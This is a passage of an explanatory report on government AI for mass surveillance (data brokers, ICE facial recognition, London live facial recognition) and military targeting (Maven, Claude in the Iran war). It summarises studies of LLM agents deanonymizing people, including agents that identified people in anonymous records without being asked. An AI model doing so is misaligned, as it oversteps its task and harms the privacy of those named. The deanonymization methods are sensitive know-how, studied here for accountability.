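# Government use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and what the people affected can find out about it

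## What the subject covers and who is affected

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to monitor large populations and to find and strike military targets. In surveillance, software searches more phone locations, number plates, faces and messages than human analysts could review, and picks out people or places for attention. In war, software searches drone footage and satellite images for targets, and some weapons attack without an operator. Much of this work is secret. The people affected are those a system watches or may strike, and many are not citizens of the state that runs it. They can rarely find out much about these systems, though the amount varies between groups.

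Anyone in the United States who carries a phone with ordinary apps on it may be affected. Data brokers buy information from apps and web browsers and sell it to advertisers. *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that they also sell it to police departments and federal agencies. One buyer was the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces US gun laws. Its tool, Webloc, shows which phones were in a chosen area at a chosen time. *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (Tau and Richer, 2026) reports that the agency ran more than 300 searches without a warrant, over 200 of them for active cases. It dropped the tool after objections from two members of Congress, who had obtained a briefing and published the number of searches. Phone owners cannot learn from that number whether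 a search returned their phone. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* describes this as normal, reporting that people in bought datasets get no notice and no chance to object, and that in many cases defence lawyers and courts do not know about the data either.

Some people learn they were flagged, usually because the analysis led to a confrontation. Border Patrol flagged an overnight work trip by Alek Schott, a driver from the Houston area, and sheriff's deputies then held him at the roadside for more than an hour, the San Antonio Observer reports. The flag came from a programme that records number plates across the country. Associated Press' *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025) revealed that an algorithm in the programme flags vehicles because of their routes, starting points and destinations. Drivers don't learn any of this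 from being stopped. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey describes officers stopping flagged cars on a pretext, and some of the cameras were inside ordinary traffic equipment. Schott's lawyers take credit for exposing the programme in Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025).

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died on the night of 2–3 February 2024, when the United States struck some 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. His home in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town on the Syrian border, was about 500 metres from houses where an Iranian-backed militia stored weapons, according to Tawfeeq's CNN report the following week, *‘We hold the US responsible,’ says brother of Iraqi student killed*. His brother asked why nobody had warned the residents. How al-Rawi died is uncertain. His brother told CNN that neighbours saw a stray rocket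 from the burning weapons store hit a car beside al-Rawi, while The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) attributes the explosion to a US missile.

Almost a year later the family received a two-line letter of condolence from a US general, which said nothing about the circumstances. In the month of the strikes, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had told Bloomberg that machine learning helped to identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) records two answers that Central Command gave when reporters asked about this two years later. The answers are hard to reconcile. One was that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, and the other was that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer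 had described. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second answer implies that nobody kept a record of the intelligence behind each strike. It might also mean only that the spokesperson had no access to such a record. Either way, the claim that AI helped to kill al-Rawi is an inference from a general statement about that night. The magazine Prospect overstates the evidence when it writes that Airwars "confirmed" AI targeting, and its claim about AI's part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is equally uncertain.

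### Two distinctions

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or a large part of a population, without prior suspicion of each person watched. Targeted surveillance starts from a suspect, as when police get permission to tap one person's phone. The distinction is less clear when an agency searches data it has bought. Most of ATF's searches belonged to particular investigations, but the data covered everyone whose apps reported a location, and a search by place returns whoever was there. Some tools can then track those people elsewhere. *Penlink named as one of the tech companies allegedly supporting ICE* (Cox and Malo, 2026) summarises material on systems bought by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that can watch a neighbourhood or a single block for phones and track them from workplace to home.

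Nobody suspected the drivers in the Border Patrol programme until an algorithm picked them out. It therefore helps to consider how an agency gathered its data separately from how it singled out a person. AI mainly affects the second step, because it reduces the work of searching existing records. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans.

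The other distinction is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, while a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In principle, the test is simply whether a person approved the specific attack.

The dispute is over how much of a check human approval provides. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, a system that at one stage marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. The source would spend about 20 seconds on each and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Researchers use the term automation bias for this tendency to trust a computer's output and stop checking it. If that describes most operators, a decision-support system used at speed is effectively an autonomous weapon.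 But an operator can still refuse a target, which is a safeguard that an autonomous weapon lacks, and 20 seconds per target reflects how an army chose to use the software. A commander who confines an autonomous weapon to an area known to be empty of civilians might also exercise more judgement before the attack than a hurried operator does during it.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, points out that the directive gives no guidance on what is appropriate or who decides.

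### Four affected publics

How people can find out about a system depends heavily on their legal relationship to the state that runs it. American debate mostly concerns citizens, but non-citizens who live in the country can be the intended subjects. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security asked companies how advertising data might help with deportations, Tau and Richer report. The Supreme Court ruled in June that police need a warrant when they ask technology companies to identify the phones present in an area, but the ruling does not stop ICE from buying similar data, according to commentary collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

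Another group is people abroad whose data a government collects. One American programme, which needs no court order for each person, targeted the communications of nearly 300,000 people in 2024, according to Patel. It also collects what Americans write to those people, so the groups overlap. Other states have such reach too. Researchers at the University of Toronto have listed El Salvador's national police and Hungarian intelligence agencies among Webloc's customers. The last group is people who live where strikes fall, like the al-Rawi family.

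Only citizens can vote in US national elections. People in the United States can sue the government whether or not they are citizens, but they must show that they were themselves harmed, a requirement called standing. Foreigners abroad can file a case too, but US courts have generally held that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, does not protect them. Judges have also usually declined to review military strikes.

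The right to request documents is the most widely shared. The Freedom of Information Act lets a person in any country ask a US agency for records, while the Privacy Act, which covers files about oneself, is mainly for US citizens and permanent residents. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, asks requesters for as much detail as possible so that staff can locate the records. This weakens the right for people who do not know that a file exists or which agency holds it, because they have little detail to give.

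A person's own government may not be able to help much. The White House first said it had told Iraq about the February 2024 strikes in advance. Iraq denied this, and the White House then admitted the error, as Tawfeeq reported at the time.

### Secrecy and the double black box

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, which limits who may see it. The United States has three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage disclosure could do. To see a classified document, a person needs both a security clearance at the right level and a need for the document in their work. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview with the law professor Ashley Deeks, gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer on a case about nuclear secrets, who can see the nuclear information but nothing about a counter-terrorism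 operation. A few senior officials can see nearly everything, but Alan Rozenshtein, the interviewer and a former government lawyer, remembers not knowing what was going on two feet away from him.

Classification accounts for only part of what people do not know. Governments usually justify it by saying that they cannot tell the public about their sources and technology without also revealing them to adversaries. However, nothing in the reporting on ATF suggests that its searches were classified, and the agency acknowledged buying location data when a congressman asked at a hearing. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, finds that the intelligence agencies, the most secretive part of the government, have now published a report on their data purchases, and calls on Congress to require disclosure from federal law enforcement as well.

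Deeks, who worked as a legal adviser at the National Security Council, uses the phrase "double black box" for AI inside institutions that work in secret. The outer box is the institution's secrecy, and the inner box is the AI itself. A neural network turns data into a recommendation through a very large number of numerical settings, and even its designers usually cannot tell which of them led to a particular result. Deeks is concerned with four duties that any government owes the public: to act lawfully, to act competently, to answer for its mistakes and to give reasons.

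Secrecy already makes each of these hard to check, and Deeks's Just Security essay *The Double Black Box* explains how AI makes it harder. An overseer who wants to know whether an operation was legal must now also establish whether the AI tool complied with the law. To judge whether a decision was sensible, the overseer must judge the quality of a prediction. Blame for a bad outcome may lie with an official, an operator or whoever built the software. Officials could already avoid giving reasons because a matter was classified, and when they use AI they may not have full reasons to give.

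Secrecy and the opacity of AI each weaken the remedy for the other. The remedy for secrecy is to give a few trusted people access: congressional committees, inspectors general, government lawyers, and the special court that approves intelligence surveillance. But they cannot question an AI system as they would a witness, and Deeks expects government lawyers to struggle even to trace the data used to train an algorithm, particularly when a contractor trained it. The remedy for opaque AI is scrutiny by many outsiders. In an open case, a judge can ask why a benefits agency's algorithm made a recommendation and refuse to accept "I don't know". Over time, such rulings might push developers towards systems whose recommendations can be explained. But secret uses seldom come before an open court, and the outside experts who could test the system do not know that it exists.

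Deeks describes to Rozenshtein and colleagues an experiment that shows how many choices can be hidden inside a system. Lisa Shay and co-workers asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write software that would detect speeding in real driving data. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The programs produced very different numbers of tickets for the same drivers, because someone had to decide, for instance, whether three seconds over the limit counts. The law of armed conflict is far less exact than a speed limit. A reviewer could at least find these programmers' choices in their code, which is not true of what a neural network learns from examples.

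Rozenshtein objects that people are black boxes too, and often give false reasons for what they did without knowing it. Deeks agrees but replies that Congress can call an official back and keep asking questions until the answers fit together, which would be harder with a machine. She also doubts that explainable AI will solve the problem soon, since a system can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its result. She assumes in her book that AI able to match people across most tasks is not imminent, and expects the problem to get worse if that assumption is wrong.

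Patel, who co-directs the national security programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accepts Deeks's thesis but mainly questions whether the checks Deeks relies on are strong enough. She especially questions the hope that technology companies will join Congress, allies and others in restraining the government. Deeks concedes that companies may be careless about training data or misstate how reliable their products are. Patel adds that the companies have lobbied hard for AI in national security and against regulation. She concludes that bolder reforms deserve consideration even if they are out of reach for now.

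Events since that review partly support her. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which is more resistance than Patel expected from the industry. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which can exclude its products from government systems. The Independent reports that OpenAI, a competitor, agreed to supply its technology for classified work. According to Airwars, the US military was still using Anthropic's model to help with targeting in Iran.

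## How AI makes it possible to watch a whole population

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance was mostly about analysing data, since the government could already collect or buy a lot of it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*. Previously, people had to read the data, and no government had enough people to read all of it.

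Surveillance of this kind has five steps: collection, data fusion, identification, scoring and human follow-up. AI makes every step cheaper, but some much more than others. Errors can occur at any step and often carry over into later ones.

### The five steps

Governments collect pictures from street cameras and number-plate readers, location records from phones, intercepted messages, and files bought from data brokers. At this step AI mainly makes the material searchable, by reading a plate from a photograph or by transcribing and translating a call. If a plate reader confuses two characters, it records the wrong car at the scene. Techdirt's *False positives* reports that such errors are increasing as Flock Safety, an American company, installs more cameras. Police can search Flock's cameras nationwide, so a misreading in one town can lead to a stop in another.

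Data fusion means joining records from many sources into one file on a person or place. This used to require a shared key, such as a social security number, or a clerk who could tell that two spellings of a name belonged to the same man. Language models can make that judgement from context, and they can read free text such as case notes. The danger is that software may join the wrong records, such as one person's arrest and another's address, and every later step will then treat the combined record as one person's.

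Identification puts a name to a face, a phone or an online account. Checking a face against one passport photo is much easier than finding it among millions of photographs, because every extra candidate adds another chance of a false match.

Agencies use scoring to pick out people for closer attention, as Border Patrol does with an algorithm that scores drivers' routes. Language models can also infer things nobody recorded, such as personality traits and likely political orientation, according to Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University (Bang and Gallagher, *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*). Errors in scoring are the hardest to measure. An agency can check a plate number against the photograph, but there is no list of which drivers on unusual routes were really smuggling, so the agency may not know its false-positive rate.

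In the last step, an analyst checks the flag or an officer stops the person. AI helps least with this step. It can write a summary for the analyst, but someone still has to go to the person's house.

### What cost used to prevent

Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency (NSA) who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would have to save someone so rare for its most important targets, which limited surveillance independently of the law. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes that limit. Rostoum concludes that the cost of watching one more person approaches zero, which is roughly true of reading a file but less true of investigating someone.

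Suppose the US government wanted to review a file on each of the country's roughly 330 million people. At ten minutes a file, the review would take 55 million hours, or a year's work for about 27,500 full-time analysts. At $50 an hour, it would cost $2.75 billion. The United States could afford to do this once, but files go out of date, and a monthly review would need 330,000 analysts and cost $33 billion a year.

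If a language model reads each file for two cents, reviewing the whole population once costs $6.6 million, and reviewing it every month costs about $79 million a year.

Two cents is an assumption that only makes sense for a short file that a cheap model reads once. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) measured the cost of a harder task. They used AI agents, which are models that search the web and take further steps without a person directing them, to work out whose phone had produced a set of locations. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. At that price, 330 million files would cost about $739 million, 112 times the first estimate and about a quarter of the analysts' bill. The work would take about 10,700 agents running day and night for a year.

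However, a human investigator would probably need more than ten minutes to do the same job. If it took two hours, the human total would be $33 billion. An agency also has no reason to spend $2.24 on every person. It could have a cheap model read every file and pass one in a hundred to an AI agent, for about $14 million in total. These figures exclude the cost of data, storage and engineers, but they suggest that the cost of analysis no longer stops a rich country's government from analyzing everyone's files.

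### Why most flags can be wrong

AI makes it easier to screen a whole population, but the results can be unreliable even when the error rate is low. Suppose a system screens 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are real targets. If it detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will produce 990 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. Only 9% of the people it flags will be targets, because innocent people outnumber targets by about 10,000 to one.

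A second check can solve the problem if it is independent of the first. If everyone flagged goes through another test with the same error rates, about 980 true targets and ten innocent people remain flagged. Having an analyst spend ten minutes on each flag as the second test costs less than $100,000. But the analyst needs different evidence, because someone who looks at the same blurred photograph will tend to repeat the software's mistake.

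Police do not always make that independent check. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that officers in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating possible face matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. Britain's police inspectorate examined searches that compare a picture from a past crime with stored photographs. It found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some did too little to corroborate it before acting, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Users also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so careless follow-up harms them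 more.

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems, including Flock's license plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a police platform in Xinjiang, China. They list users ignoring the rules as one feature that can make human oversight meaningless, and they found such features in both democracies and autocracies.

### Naming people in anonymous data

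Much of the data that governments can buy contains no names, and companies often call it anonymous. Researchers have known for years that a few details can single a person out, but attaching a name usually took hours of skilled work. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models could do that work. The measures that matter in all of them are recall, the share of people whom the system correctly names, and precision, the share of its answers that are right.

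The largest study is by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Most of them work at ETH Zurich and one is at Anthropic. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose real names were known because they had linked their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. The cost was $1 to $4 a person.

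In a second test, closer to what a government with a large database might do, the researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Software converted a summary of each account into numbers representing its meaning, then picked the 100 accounts closest to each profile. One model chose the best of these, a stronger model checked the choice, and the system reported a match only when its confidence was high enough. When 99% of its matches were correct, the system matched 45% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method at the same precision. Most of the gain came from the models' reasoning, since the numerical search alone matched only 4%.

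Larger pools of candidates made matching harder, but only gradually. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and the researchers project 27% for 100 million. People who write more are also easier to match. When the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two accounts and tried to rejoin them, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

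People who link their own accounts were probably not trying hard to hide, so the recall figures are likely too high for people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real use. I would give less weight to their projection for rare targets. They estimate that when only one account in 10,000 has a match, as in the screening example above, their method would still find 9% of the users who have one, at 90% precision. That precision would require no more than about one false match per million accounts without a match. They tested only about 5,000 such accounts, so even if they found no errors, the real false-match rate could be as high as 0.06%. In that case, nearly all the matches would be wrong.

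Thees and colleagues tested whether AI agents could identify people from location data, the kind of data that ATF searched with Webloc. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone signals around each person's real home and workplace. The agents assumed that each person lived where the phone was at night, looked up the building in a public register, and searched directories and social media for a resident who fitted the workplace. They named 19 people and were right about 18 of them, a precision of 94.7%. In a similar experiment in 2007, a researcher named about 5% of drivers. Because the Swiss sample is small, the true precision could be as low as about 74%. The method also partly depends on registers that some countries lack, and the agents did badly with blocks of flats, where many people share an address.

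Removing names from text does not give much protection either. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, and the best models identified the person in 47–48% of them. The models' confidence ratings helped separate correct answers from wrong ones. Across the six strongest systems, 18–45% of all answers were correct, compared with 89–97% of those marked high-confidence. Models instructed to respect privacy named far fewer people, but in 37% of the cases where they withheld a name, they had already found it. Two of the five best performers were open-weight models, which a government can run on its own computers without the developer seeing how it uses them.

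AI agents sometimes identify people in anonymous records without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary analytical tasks with anonymous records and a second source that contained names. Without being asked to identify anyone, one model linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers also had an agent read 40 search histories, chosen because they kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and it named ten of the people. Results depend on the model. Given two slightly altered film ratings and 1,000 possible users, GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time, compared with 56% for an older method and 53% for Claude 4.5.

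### How US immigration enforcement uses these tools

ICE has tools for all five steps. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that the agency receives taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger information from airport security. People gave the government this information for other reasons, and some of it may be out of date. An old address from a tax return can lead officers to whoever lives there now.

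ICE also runs a national location-tracking programme in its investigations branch. *ICE contract reveals nationwide architecture behind HSI’s National Tracking Program* (Kimery, 2026) describes the programme as little known until a contract revealed how it is organised.

ICE is building a shared layer of data and AI across its enforcement systems to join its records. It had already deployed 12 AI applications by October, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). In April 2025, ICE ordered ImmigrationOS from the data-analysis company Palantir for about $30 million, to combine records and score people. The contract calls for software that helps choose whom to arrest first, tracks who has left the country and follows each case through to deportation, but how the software ranks people is much less clear.

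To identify someone with Mobile Fortify, an agent photographs their face with a phone, and the app searches for it in several government databases. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) traces the app to technology for border crossings, where travellers stand still in good light and usually carry a document that can confirm the result. Few of these conditions hold on a street. Agents used the app in early 2026 during a large operation in Minneapolis that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests, according to the city. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, call the technology integral to the campaign, though the arrest total does not show how many arrests began with a scan.

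The number of users may grow quickly. ICE planned to give a related app, with access to a database of 250 million entries, to more than 1,200 local police departments in 32 states, according to *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026). *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that officers would use it to check immigration status. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some departments already had it.

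Watching a whole population with AI still takes people. *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE plans to spend over $100 million on a network of analysts who will handle identity queries from field offices. This fits the cost example, in which AI makes the first pass nearly free and follow-up becomes the main expense.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

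Some of this arithmetic can be checked against figures that British police publish. In live facial recognition, a camera scans everyone who walks past and software compares each face with a watchlist. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%, none of which led to an arrest. A later police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives more than 2,100 arrests in all and 12 false alerts for "last year". The false-alert count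 probably differs because it covers a different twelve months.

This is about 300 times lower than the 0.1% in the screening example, and it shows that a system can keep false alerts to a manageable number. But London compares each face with a limited list. If that list has 10,000 people on it, a database of 250 million is 25,000 times as long, and if false matches grew in proportion, about one search in 12 would match a stranger. London's record therefore doesn't establish how accurate ICE's apps are. This calculation doesn't estimate their error rate either, because ICE may require a closer match than London does.

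Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The police replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the racial makeup of the crowd that passed the cameras. If half of the crowd was Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If the crowd resembled London as a whole, where 13.5% of residents were Black at the 2021 census, it would happen about four times in a million. The police often choose where to put the cameras, so the crowd may well have differed from the city's population. Black passers-by are also more likely to be falsely matched if the watchlist includes many Black people, even if the software itself is unbiased.

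A correct alert also doesn't necessarily mean that the person is a wanted criminal. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* points out that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some may have been on the list for other reasons, such as police wanting to check their court conditions.

Live facial recognition leads to far more arrests in some places than in others. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests among more than 470,000 passers-by over six months, and *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports plans for more in the West End and Soho. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the railway police spent £320,000 scanning over 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.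 At Croydon's rate, that many scans would have led to about 180 arrests. Where police put the cameras and whom they put on the list may affect the number of arrests more than how well the software matches faces.

Police in Sussex call their facial recognition system 100 per cent accurate because all 61 of its alerts, from 180,000 faces, were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. But 61 alerts are too few to be sure, since a system that got one alert in 20 wrong would still have about a 4 per cent chance of getting 61 right in a row.

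Police in London are now also testing handheld scans, much like those of ICE. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 officers are taking part and objects that they can scan people without consent. A van's camera scans everyone and the software picks someone out, but an officer with a handheld device chooses whom to scan, so the officer's own bias affects who is scanned before any software is used.

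### Would the US military watch Americans this way?

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Nazzaro that it "seems unlikely" the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, denied that the Pentagon wanted this and said the department is "not the FBI". Poor data is another reason for doubt, because location records from brokers have gaps and people don't always have their phones with them.

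The public evidence partly supports this view. The domestic programmes described above belong to immigration authorities and police, and no public evidence shows the Pentagon using AI to monitor the whole American population. But the law restricts less than Daniels's remark implies. Bang and Gallagher report that the Defense Department has bought location and browsing data. A 2022 intelligence report found that agencies treated such purchases as public information that they could analyse without a warrant, though how far the law allows this is a separate question. Bang and Gallagher also cite a New York Times report that Anthropic accepted NSA use of its models on material collected under surveillance law, but resisted a request to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. If that is accurate, somebody in the department wanted at least the option of using the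 models this way.

Poor data is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The Swiss agents worked from imperfect signals and named no one when the evidence was thin. An agency could accept weaker evidence and more errors, and most of the harm would fall on the people it wrongly flagged. I think Daniels is probably right that the Pentagon was not planning to watch everyone, but its intentions can change much faster than it could build the databases and software. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Nazzaro that uses tend to come after the infrastructure, and that people should look at what the government can already do.

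## How AI proposes targets, and how weapons strike without an operator

Armed forces, like police and intelligence agencies, collect far more than their analysts can look at. Some American drones filmed around the clock over Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed the footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from one company's satellites. The US military first brought AI into targeting to review this kind of material. AI now has some part in nearly every step between a sensor and a strike, and some drones can carry out the strike after losing contact with their operator.

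### From sensor to strike

Planners choose some targets years before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command keeps a list of targets that American analysts have compiled over decades, and that people recheck the entries in the last day or two before a strike. Other targets, such as a missile launcher on a lorry, appear only once the fighting starts. Albergotti reports that AI helps mostly with these.

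Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the US military plans its strikes. When a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Specialists match targets with weapons, and a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes to the commander. Other staff then turn the results into a war plan and orders for particular units.

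RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from a British defence institute, lists the parts of this work that AI tools now assist or perform. For a missile launcher that a drone has just filmed, the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Puts video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Decide where to point the sensors |
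| Detection | Marks objects that look like launchers | Confirm or reject the label |
| Matching | Compares the object with other sensors and intelligence records | Judge whether they all describe the same thing |
| Ranking | Sorts targets by type and importance | Set the priorities and choose |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes aircraft and munitions, with time, distance and fuel | Pick an option |
| Legal check | Estimates harm to civilians nearby | A lawyer advises the commander |
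| Approval | Sends the file to the responsible officer | The officer approves or refuses |
| Strike and assessment | Passes on the order and helps assess the damage | A crew fires, and analysts judge the result |

Software may do more of the legal check than this. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That could mean anything from looking up a rule to judging whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive compared with the military gain. The law of war requires that last judgement, which is by far the hardest part to automate.

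Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes AI targeting as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If four successive steps were each right 95% of the time and nobody corrected the errors, only 81% of targets would be free of them. People are supposed to make those corrections, but a series of checks can look more independent than it is. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain*, published in Artificial Bureaucracy, retells how the United States came to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav supply agency and worked out its location from three outdated maps. Each later review relied on the one before, so the target looked as well vetted as the hundreds of others that NATO struck without incident. The process did not involve AI, and AI would not have helped if it had relied on the same maps.

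### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, drew on 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a lot since then.

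Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the video and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. Palantir's software combines these detections with everything else on the map and moves them through the approval process. Baker used product demonstrations and training material to work out what users see. A user turns a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks, and the detection moves from left to right through columns for each stage of the decision. The software offers a ranked list of weapons, and an officer picks one.

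Much of the time saved is in gathering data and moving it between systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

The programme added large language models in 2024. They let officers ask questions in ordinary English and summarise documents. According to a former technology chief of the programme, they also help officers look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Nobody has published the measurements behind those numbers.

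In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The goal by 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Baker calculates that this leaves each person 72 seconds per decision. Some decisions would be to reject a target, which may take less time.

In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, states that Maven supported almost all US strikes.

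A strike counts as "supported" even if an officer used Maven only to choose the aircraft, and many targets in the first days probably came from lists that people had drawn up long before. The totals therefore show how many strikes went through the software, but give little indication of how many targets it found. Still, the system has become routine. Harper reports that its users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

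Much less information about accuracy is public. In US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, Tech Brew reports. Airwars adds that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The models have probably improved since, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in Iran. The published percentages also combine missed targets with false identifications, such as labeling a water tanker as a launcher, which could lead someone to bomb the tanker.

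### What Claude had to do with it

Anthropic's model Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions when the war began, and sources disagree about how far it shaped the choice of targets.

Several reports describe AI as playing a large part in proposing targets. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) cites multiple sources familiar with US operations who said that tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. According to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), the Wall Street Journal listed "target identification" among Claude's uses. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists within minutes of a strike. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* (OODA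 Loop) excerpts a Washington Post report whose headline puts Claude at the centre of the campaign, but whose opening paragraph credits the targeting to Maven.

Other accounts describe Claude's role in Maven as closer to an assistant's. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that does not directly recommend targets and mainly makes the other parts of Maven easier to use. Albergotti's sources told him that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven itself can suggest and rank targets. Baker writes that no language model detects targets, processes radar or pairs weapons with targets.

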